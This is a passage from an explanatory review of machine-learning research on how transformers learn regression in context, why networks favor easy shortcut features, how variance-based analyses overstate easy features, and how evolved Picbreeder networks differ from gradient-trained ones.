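These transformers also may not run any textbook algorithm exactly. If a network ran least squares, a small change to the prompt that misled the network should mislead least squares too. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that such attacks transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. They also transfer poorly between transformers trained from different random starting weights, so these networks may not all compute the same function on unfamiliar prompts.

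### Division by normalization

Attention makes multiplication easy, which is one reason to expect transformers to use gradient descent or Newton's method rather than a formula that needs division. But most transformers also contain layer normalization, which can be used to divide. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, used it to build the least-squares formula into a two-layer transformer with linear attention and four-dimensional activations.

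The task was to fit a line with an intercept, whose slope is C/V, where V is the variance of the example inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs. In the second layer, attention produces activations of the form

(V, εC, −εC, −V),

where ε is very small. Their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so dividing by it turns the second entry into √2 ε C/V. The slope is now available up to a known factor. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), V = 0.25 and C = 0.5, which gives the correct slope of 2.

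Hagiwara then trained a network to output the least-squares prediction, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The trained network mainly used this formula rather than steps of gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a similar result with masked attention, in which items can't attend to later ones. Each result comes from a single numerical example, and the penalty favors networks with few nonzero weights, such as the hand-built solution. Still, the results show that adding one ordinary component can make a different algorithm easy to express, and that training can then find it.

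### Pretrained language models

All these networks were trained only on regression prompts. Language models are trained on ordinary text, yet they can also learn a task from examples in a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do so.

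Some of their evidence comes from the weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, scaled to the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMa-7B's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is weak on its own, because many different matrices give the same attention scores.

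The order of the examples provides a better test. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably, more than when they trained the model on the examples with methods that do depend on order. This rules out an exact match with the construction or with least squares, though the model could still combine something similar with processes that depend on position.

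Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with training on the same examples. They used four text-classification datasets and up to eight examples, and trained either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next words the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared words were. Prompting and training differed clearly on all three measures. On the news dataset, training on eight examples reached 42% accuracy, and training on 512 reached 69%.

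These results count against the idea that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against the construction, because there gradient descent adjusts a small linear model represented in the activations, not the language model's weights. The researchers chose value matrices as a plausible stand-in and acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities. But nobody has shown that the construction describes a language model. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), which derives the construction again, warns against treating it as an explanation of how practical transformers learn from prompts.

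### Learning an algorithm precisely

An iterative algorithm should become more accurate with more steps and work on problems of any scale. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers for both properties on noiseless problems with five unknowns and 20 equations.

At first, deeper transformers improved faster than gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found, but then progress nearly stopped. Going from 32 to 64 layers left the mean squared error around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. When the researchers made the target outputs ten times larger, the error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about 10⁸. With gradient descent, Newton's method or least squares, predictions are proportional to the targets, so the squared error should rise by a factor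 of only 100. The transformer had learned a good approximation for targets of the size seen in training, but not one of these algorithms.

Part of the problem is that a single layer of softmax attention can't square its inputs exactly, as Liu and colleagues proved, and gradient descent depends on accurate multiplication. Even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply numbers had an error of about 10⁻⁶. The researchers therefore turned to architectures that compute polynomials, including linear attention and a network called BaseConv, which multiplies activations directly. With hand-written weights, BaseConv ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

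Ordinary training on the full task got BaseConv's error down only to about 10⁻⁵. It didn't find the algorithm, even though the network could express it almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues then tried an easier task, in which the network received a current estimate of the solution and had to output the gradient at that point. Standard training still stalled. They traced this to the random choice of problems in each training batch, because once the error is tiny, the differences between batches obscure the direction of improvement. When they adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates, the error on this easier task fell to 10⁻¹³.

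The trained BaseConv network, applied repeatedly in an outer loop, solved the original problems to a precision of about 10⁻¹² and handled larger targets far better than the transformer. Linear attention trained in the same way was just as precise on the original problems, but it generalized about as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. So a network could be nearly perfect on a single step without having learned the general rule.

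Liu and colleagues had to choose the algorithm for the network to learn, and they supplied the loop themselves. They could train a network to perform up to four steps at once, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰, but not to solve the whole problem precisely from examples of questions and answers. As with parity, feedback on intermediate steps let the network learn a solution it could represent. But such feedback doesn't always determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), transformers trained on written-out solution steps learned a faster method than the one they were shown. The faster method adds part of the previous step to each new one.

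## Easy and hard features in the same data

Each regression prompt contained a single rule, but other data contain several features that predict the same label. A photograph of a duck usually shows water, so a network trained to recognize ducks could get most of its training examples right by detecting either the duck or the water. Researchers can build artificial data with two such features, choose how reliable each one is and how hard it is to extract, and see which one a trained network uses. If ease of extraction affects which features networks learn, they should sometimes use an easy feature instead of a more reliable one.

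### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that they do. They trained small fully connected networks on strings of 32 bits. Half the bits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read, and the other half contained a hard one, the XOR of two particular bits. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%. To find out which feature a network relied on, they tested it on data where only one of the two still predicted the label.

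The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. The two features' errors were independent, so when the features disagreed, the hard one was more likely to be right. The best strategy was therefore to follow the hard feature every time.

The 256 training examples contained enough information to find the hard feature. There are 120 ways to choose two bits out of 16. The XOR of the right pair matches about 90% of the labels, while the XOR of a wrong pair matches about half, give or take three percentage points. A program that checked all 120 pairs would easily find the right one.

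Before training, a linear probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with about 75% accuracy but couldn't read the hard one, which may help explain why the networks favored the easy feature. They learned it first even in runs where it matched only 65% of the labels. Their reliance on it declined as they learned the hard feature but never disappeared, although the best strategy was to ignore it.

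Probes could decode the easy feature from trained networks even when it was unrelated to the label. They could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better. In this experiment, being able to decode the hard feature was therefore good evidence that a network used it, but being able to decode the easy feature was no evidence of use.

### Colors, shapes and textures

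Hermann and Lampinen also used images of simple objects, each with one of ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures. They tested two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Linear probes on the upper layers of untrained copies decoded color most accurately, then shape, then texture.

The researchers then trained the classifiers on images in which two of the features always went together, so either one predicted every label. Afterwards, color was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, training even made the less favored feature harder to decode.

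When one feature determined the label and another was correlated with it, probes generally decoded the correlated feature no better after training than before, and often worse. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the two features matched 90% of the time. The image results are weaker evidence than the bit-string results because they measure what a probe could decode rather than what the classifiers relied on.

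### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term predictivity for how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability for how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They call a feature a shortcut if it is more available but less predictive than another, which they call the core feature. Many shortcuts stop working outside the training data. For example, a network that recognizes ducks by the water around them can miss a duck walking on grass. Researchers also use the more general term simplicity bias for the tendency of training to find simple functions.

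To control both properties, the researchers gave each example two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. They drew each value from a bell curve centered at +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so its sign predicts the class. A predictivity of 90% requires μ ≈ 1.28, and 85% requires μ ≈ 1.04. The network's input was a vector of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

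where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c, called amplification, set how large each feature is in the input.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable because it adds information. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the best classifier for these data gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

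When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks had little bias, but networks with just one hidden layer of ReLUs were biased. Passing the core feature through random non-linear layers, which makes it harder to recover, also increased the bias.

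Amplifying a feature doesn't change how many neurons a network needs to compute it, because if the feature is 64 times smaller in the input, a neuron can use weights 64 times larger. Ease therefore can't explain the preference for amplified features if we measure it by neurons or layers, but it could if we measure it by the size of the weights.

In images, a feature can be larger because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used each shape's color as a feature. A ResNet-18 classifier relied more on the larger shape's color, and when the circle was four times as large as the square, it relied more on the circle's color even if that color was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the image than the object does. It may also explain why networks trained on ImageNet, a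 large collection of photographs, classify mainly by texture, while Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on shape. Whether shape or texture is more available seems to depend on the images.

More realistic images gave similar results. Each image in the Waterbirds dataset shows a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its color.

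### The neural tangent kernel

One theory explains why networks learn large features first. A small gradient step on one training example also changes the network's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a step on x′ changes the output for x. It is the dot product of the gradients of the outputs for x and x′ with respect to all the weights. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that K stays almost constant.

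With squared error and a constant kernel, training splits into independent parts. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs over the training examples that K only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. After time t with learning rate η, the remaining error along that pattern is

e^(−ηλt) × the original error.

Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1. When the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error along the second is still at 63%. The network learns the labels quickly if they mostly align with patterns that have large eigenvalues.

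For a linear network, K is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. Making a feature 8 times larger therefore multiplies its eigenvalue by 64, so the network learns it 64 times as fast.

Learning speed alone doesn't explain which feature a network ends up using, because the network eventually learns the slower patterns too. To study which feature it uses, Hermann and colleagues analyzed the function that a wide network with one hidden layer learns. They proved that linear networks have no preference for the more amplified feature, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α × μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. By this formula, a feature with 80% predictivity outweighs one with 90% once its amplification is 1.52 times as large. But the proof assumes that examples within a class hardly vary, and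 it uses a simplified version of the kernel. The difference also appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of small variation. They considered linear networks and data that form clusters, most of them examples in which the shortcut works. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight that training gives to a cluster's direction is

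π / (σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With a variance of 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 10% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So even a linear network can depend on a shortcut when the examples vary enough. This isn't a preference for ease, though. These weights are the best linear fit to the training data, in which the shortcut usually works.

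Lim and colleagues then measured the availability of labels in larger networks, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely the labels line up with the eigenvectors of K that have the largest eigenvalues. After 1,000 training steps, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels in all four datasets. The difference was 0.098 for handwritten digits whose color predicted the label, but only 0.015 to 0.020 for the other three datasets. For Waterbirds, it was 0.015 ± 0.045 with the usual loss, which is no clear difference, and 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared error.

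The test on photographs is also less independent than it looks, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after inspecting the networks' predictions. For Waterbirds, they counted an image as positive only if it showed a waterbird on water. The predictions matched these labels on about 83% of test images and the true labels on about 82%, so the network had also learned a good deal about birds. It classified 47% of waterbirds on land as waterbirds, but did so for only 24% of landbirds on water.

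A ResNet-18 trained from random weights to tell dogs from cats relied on the animals' color, which predicted the label in 95% of the training images. The same architecture relied more on the animals themselves after first learning to classify ImageNet photographs, which include dogs and cats. The availability scores reversed in the same way. Availability therefore depends on a network's current weights as well as its architecture. Another experiment went against the theory. With smaller birds and no earlier training, the background had lower availability than the true labels throughout, yet the final predictions matched the background better. Lim and colleagues suspect that another shortcut interfered, because most of the training images showed landbirds and the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time.

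A competing explanation of shortcuts is that training tends to favor large margins, meaning solutions that separate the classes widely, but this can't be the only cause. When Lim and colleagues counteracted this tendency with a penalty on large outputs, their networks still learned the shortcuts.

A fixed kernel can't describe how a network develops new features. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) studied inputs made of many patterns, where the label depends on how many of k relevant patterns are present. They proved that gradient descent can train a network with one hidden layer to solve such problems. The network first finds the relevant patterns roughly, then improves its detectors and finally learns to classify. A linear model with a fixed set of features can't do as well on all these problems unless the number of features or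 the size of the weights grows exponentially with k. The kernel therefore describes early training and extremely wide networks better than it describes everything a practical network learns.

### Noisy parities in two architectures

A feature that is easy for one kind of network may be harder for another. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a small transformer with a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), on the same features. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of d bits. Paren set its predictivity by making it disagree with the label in some examples, and its availability by changing d, since longer parities are harder to learn.

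Both architectures learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, with 10,000 training steps. (The transformers that failed on 8 bits in Altabaa and colleagues' tests had only 2,048 steps, and every bit counted.) More data had opposite effects on the two. With ten times as many examples, the MLP could learn parities of up to 22 bits. The transformer got worse, as these accuracies for 18 bits show:

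| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Steps in proportion to data: training | Steps in proportion to data: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the data without learning the parity. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training data in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly with ten times as many. One possible reason the more varied data slowed learning, from earlier work that Paren cites, is that a small sample repeated many times contains chance imbalances that gradient descent can follow.

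When Paren added noise to the labels, the MLP often memorized the noisy examples. The transformer was better at ignoring the noise but more sensitive to the length of the parity. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

In a test of shortcuts, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. The weak features were 2, 4 or 6 bits long. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer fitted nearly all the training data but struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more, or only at 14 bits when the weak features had 2 bits. With unlimited fresh examples, the MLP improved at every length, while the transformer often did worse.

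A preference for the easy feature can also disappear with enough data and training. Paren paired an 8-bit feature that was 85% predictive with a feature of 6 to 12 bits that was 50% to 100% predictive. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had only 256 examples, which may partly explain why they preferred an easy feature that was 80% predictive to a harder one that was 90% predictive.

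The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and the two also differed in learning rate and regularization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Paren chose the sizes so that neither network would always succeed or always fail.

### Is availability just another name for what networks learn?

If "available" means only "learned first", then the claim that networks learn available features first is true by definition. Some of Hermann and colleagues' wording is open to this objection. They introduce availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than statistics alone would predict. They also infer from networks' excessive reliance on the Waterbirds background that it is more available than the bird, and this inference is circular by itself.

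The experiments with amplification avoid the problem. The researchers chose the amplification before training any network, and the networks could have ignored it, as linear networks largely did. For Waterbirds, the researchers tested their inference by making the background smaller and less colorful, and correctly predicted that networks would then rely on it less. Paren also chose the number of bits in advance. The probes on untrained networks don't depend on training either, and they gave the right order for color, shape and texture. The objection applies more to Lim and colleagues' results, because they picked their shortcut labels by looking at what the networks had learned.

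More seriously, availability has no agreed measure. Paren lists several definitions of a simple feature: one that needs few straight pieces in the boundary between classes, one that varies slowly across inputs, one that a small network can learn, one that a probe can detect before the network is trained, and one with a short description. He expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, but they don't always. For example, amplifying a feature makes it more available without changing the size of the network needed to learn it.

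Availability also depends on the network. The MLP could learn an 18-bit parity from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps, but the transformer could not. Anyone who claims that a feature is available should therefore specify the architecture, its starting weights and the amount of training.

### When a network has to learn both features

An easy feature can keep a network from learning a hard one when both predict the same label, because the network doesn't need both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained an MLP on 32-bit inputs, with one output for the value of a single bit and another for the parity of four other bits. The two features were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly, including on new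 inputs.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, by predicting every neuron's activation from that feature's value alone. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, although the network computed both outputs from that layer in one linear step.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and learning the parity later made that feature more dominant. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing, and it grew fastest while accuracy on the parity was improving most rapidly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the two features somehow cooperate, but they don't identify a mechanism.

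Learning order explains part of the gap. When the network learned the parity first and the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The rest seems to come from the number of ways to represent a hard feature. A network can compute the XOR of two bits with an OR neuron and an AND neuron. It can also use one neuron that detects (0,1) and another that detects (1,0). The hidden activations then have quite different distances between inputs, as Hermann and Lampinen had shown in their earlier work:

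| Pair of inputs | Squared distance with OR and AND | Squared distance with one neuron per true case |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

A network may mix such solutions, so that much of its parity-related activity reflects intermediate steps instead of the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues included this activity by predicting the activations from all 16 patterns of the four parity bits. The easy feature still explained much more of the activity when the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the parity first.

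Weakly represented features are still important to the network. For each feature, the researchers calculated the average difference between activations with the feature present and absent, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. They could flip the network's answer about either feature on every input without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the parity answer took a smaller edit, as expected if parity accounts for less of the variance.

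How strongly a network represents a feature affects how a model trained on its activations uses that feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that an easy and a hard feature indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, because its larger variance had an effect like amplifying it in the input.

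### Transformers and image classifiers

Transformers showed the same bias, along with several others. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to report facts about strings of letters, such as whether a particular sequence occurred or whether the number of matching letters was odd. In the representations just before the output, simpler features and features reported earlier in the answer explained more of the variance. For sentences built from an English grammar, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance than features with two values, such as singular or plural.

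In a transformer processing strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance near the output. But in the last layer of the encoder (the part of the transformer that processes the input), nesting depth explained more.

Results for image classifiers were mixed. The networks were trained to classify an object's color, shape and texture. In networks without residual connections, color explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have them, shape explained the most, even though they still learned color first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and every question had two possible answers, both architectures represented an object's color and texture more strongly than its shape, and simple properties more strongly than relations such as "these two objects have the same color". Nearly all of these differences had disappeared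 by the last hidden layer.

The training method can also reverse the bias. MLPs trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly favored the hard feature by the end when trained with the common optimizer Adam, but not with plain gradient descent. Networks therefore commonly, but not always, represent easy features more strongly than hard ones.

### How common analyses overstate easy features

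Many methods for studying activations treat variance as a sign of importance. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let e and h be an easy and a hard feature, each equal to +1 or −1 equally often and independent of the other. Suppose a layer's activations are

3e · u + h · v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the output layer multiplies the strength along u by ⅓ and the strength along v by 1, both features reach their outputs at full strength. The network computes them equally well, but the easy feature accounts for 9/10 of the variance.

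Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here it ranks u first, so a researcher who keeps only the top component loses the hard feature entirely. Lampinen and colleagues found that the top two components in one network were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Regression has the same problem. In the example, a model that contains only the easy feature can explain 90% of the variance. That score makes the model look nearly complete, although it can't do half of what the network does.

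Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by asking whether the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both. In the example, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if only e differs, 4 if only h differs and 40 if both do. We can correlate these distances with those from a network that represents just one of the features:

| Compared with a network that represents | Correlation of squared distances |
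|---|---|
| only the easy feature | 0.99 |
| only the hard feature | 0.11 |

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect in trained networks. The representations of a network trained on both features were very similar to those of one trained on the easy feature alone. Networks can also compute the same hard feature in different ways, which makes their representations even harder to compare. In the table for XOR, the two sets of distances have a correlation of −1, although both networks compute the same function. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that the representations of networks trained on the same parities could be less similar to each other than to those of networks that computed only simple features.

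Sparse autoencoders may also miss low-variance features. They are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations with the smallest possible squared error, and leaving out a low-variance feature adds little error. Lampinen and colleagues raised this concern but didn't test it.

### Comparing networks with brains

Neuroscientists use the same methods to compare artificial networks with recordings of brain activity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the bias could affect such comparisons. Earlier research found that very different network architectures match brain recordings about equally well. A possible reason is that every architecture learns the same easy features and that these dominate the scores. In that case, a high score would show that a network shares the brain's easy features but give little evidence about the harder ones.

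The standard for a perfect score is also uncertain. Researchers often estimate a "noise ceiling" by testing how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the unpredicted variation as noise. But two people may compute the same hard feature so differently that one person's activity for it doesn't predict the other's. Researchers would then treat part of the computation as noise, and a network could reach the ceiling without computing the hard feature.

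These are warnings rather than findings about brains, since nobody has shown that brains represent easy features more strongly. Brains learn by different rules and have to save energy, which could change the bias. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss whether "bias" is the right word, because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features. They argue that the conclusions researchers draw from these analyses are biased either way.

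Interventions can confirm that a system uses a feature, but researchers usually choose what to edit using principal components, regression or clustering, so they may never test the features these methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does. In their MLP, a researcher who knew there were two outputs would soon notice that editing the strongest direction never changed one of them, and would keep looking.

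## One picture, two networks: evolved and trained

Nearly all the trained networks so far got their weights from gradient descent, so it is hard to tell how much that method affects what they learn. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred one over many generations, and gradient descent trained the other.

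### A network whose neurons are pictures

Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the center and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel of a 256-by-256 grid gives an image that records the network's entire behavior. Every hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so a single image shows all of its responses, whereas researchers can only sample the responses of a curve detector.

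The skull comes from Picbreeder, a site that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced new networks by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed further. Visitors often had no particular picture in mind and chose whatever looked interesting.

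In the evolved skull network, connections skip layers, and the neurons have various activation functions, such as a sine or a bell curve. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train this irregular wiring from random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one. They sorted the neurons into layers, gave every missing connection a weight of zero, and added neurons that copy a value from one layer to the next wherever a connection had skipped layers. The rewritten network performs exactly the same calculation.

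They then took a network with the same layers and activation functions, gave all its connections random weights and trained it on every pixel of the skull for 100,000 steps. Its picture looks identical to the original.

### Symmetry computed once or in pieces

The images from the two networks' hidden neurons look different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Some neurons show the overall shape of the skull, while others show the eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 of the neuron images are distinct, and the rest are copies. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork with fine patterns that don't resemble a skull, and the left and right sides don't match until the output layer.

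A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose the brightness at position x should be |x|. One network has a single hidden neuron, h = |x|, and the output c × h with c = 1. Another has two hidden neurons and the output a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1. The two networks draw the same picture, but they respond differently when we change a weight:

| Network | Output at x = −2 | Output at x = 2 |
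|---|---|---|
| Either one, unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| One neuron, c raised to 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Two neurons, a raised to 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network computes in separate pieces something it could compute once, as the network with two neurons does. They call it entangled if the same parts of the network affect properties that should be independent, such as the size of an apple and the shape of its stem. In a unified factored representation, the network computes each regularity once and reuses it, and different parts control different properties.

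A fractured representation isn't always a mistake. InceptionV1's mirrored pathways for dog heads look fractured by this definition, but they may preserve useful information about position.

### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights and redrew the picture for each value, a test they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull appear to wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers selected the examples in the paper but published all the sweeps.

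The same contrast appears in the networks for two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple without changing anything else. In the trained network, weights that change the apple's size also alter its stem.

The trained skull network might still contain tidy features along directions that involve many neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues plotted each layer's principal components, which looked only slightly more orderly than the individual neurons. They also varied random combinations of weights, which again gave orderly changes in the evolved network and meaningless distortions in the trained one. Neither test fully rules out such features, because principal components can miss features with low variance and a random combination of weights would rarely line up with a single feature.

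### Why training missed the symmetric design

The rewritten evolved network, like a hand-built one, proves that its architecture can express the tidy features and draw the skull with them. A network trained in the same architecture learned to draw the skull without learning those features, and its output doesn't show that they are missing.

Symmetry is easy to represent here, in the sense that it takes few neurons. A bell-curve neuron whose only input is x, with no bias, has the same activation at x and −x. A neuron whose only inputs are y and the distance from the center is symmetric too. But a neuron that combines x with other inputs usually isn't, so the simplest symmetric designs need some weights to be exactly zero. In the evolved network, missing connections supply these zeros. The trained network started with a random weight on every connection, which almost never produces a symmetric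 design, and removing connections wouldn't have lowered its loss as long as the picture was right. This probably explains part of the difference between the two networks.

Picbreeder also favored networks whose weights changed the picture in orderly ways, because an image could have many descendants only if random changes to its network's weights produced other images that people liked. Weight sweeps measure almost the same property. The trained network's loss did not reward this property, because it measured only how closely the output matched one fixed picture.

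The order in which features were discovered may also matter. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything looked like a skull. Later features could build on the existing symmetry. Gradient descent instead moved directly towards the finished skull.

### How far the result generalizes

Kumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that gradient descent can find tidy features. They write that NEAT's importance is not well understood, and that an unconventional form of gradient descent might follow a similar path. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice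 between evolution and gradient descent.

It is less clear how much the human choices mattered. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models, which process both images and text (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). With the standard settings, the images scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, hardly more than the 0.612 for random choices. The human collection scored 0.681. Assigning the model up to 1,000 different personalities raised its score to 0.665. Human choices evidently affected which pictures evolved, but the researchers didn't examine the hidden neurons, so we don't know whether tidy features also depend on people.

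The detailed comparison covers only three of the almost 10,000 images that visitors published. These three are probably not rare exceptions, because Huizinga and colleagues found in 2018 that Picbreeder networks commonly have individual weights that control the image in an orderly way.

Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder in ReLU-only networks, so the unusual mixture of activation functions doesn't explain the disorder. But the evolved networks can't be copied exactly into a ReLU network, so there is no proof that an equally tidy ReLU solution exists.

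### Keeping the evolved wiring

If missing connections make symmetry easier to find, training should do better when it starts with the evolved wiring. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They took the layered version of an evolved network and kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode the missing connections and the copying neurons. They gave the other weights new random values and trained them.

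With suitable settings, many hidden neurons became symmetric, but training never recovered the full evolved solution. Some of this symmetry may have come from the wiring rather than from training. For example, if x reaches the rest of a network only through an unbiased bell-curve neuron, every later neuron is symmetric regardless of its weights. Comparing the neurons before and after training would show how much symmetry training added.

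Do and colleagues also looked for good wiring without copying it from evolution. They trained a dense network, compared the neuron images within each layer, and randomly removed one neuron from each pair whose similarity exceeded a threshold. Then they retrained the network and repeated the process. For the skull, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining neurons were more symmetric. Other pruning methods left about as many weights but did not produce comparable order, so which connections remain matters as well as how many.

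The researchers describe the removed neurons as highly similar, but the threshold is low, at a cosine of one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With 20 active neurons this is 0.05, or an angle of 87 degrees, so the method also removes neurons that have little in common.

Depth had a sharp effect. With the same pruning procedure, a skull network with 12 layers developed symmetric neurons, but networks with 11 or 13 layers did not. The butterfly and the apple each had their own best depth. A lack of expressive power can't easily explain the failure with 13 layers, because the extra layer could copy the previous one. Depth seems to affect which solution training reaches.

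### Scoring the weight sweeps

To compare networks, Do and colleagues turned weight sweeps into a score. They added 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn, redrew the picture and asked a vision-language model to judge the change. The score is the share of weights that passed:

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity pruning, Adam optimizer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
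| Similarity pruning, Muon optimizer | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning, Muon with more internal steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved originals | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

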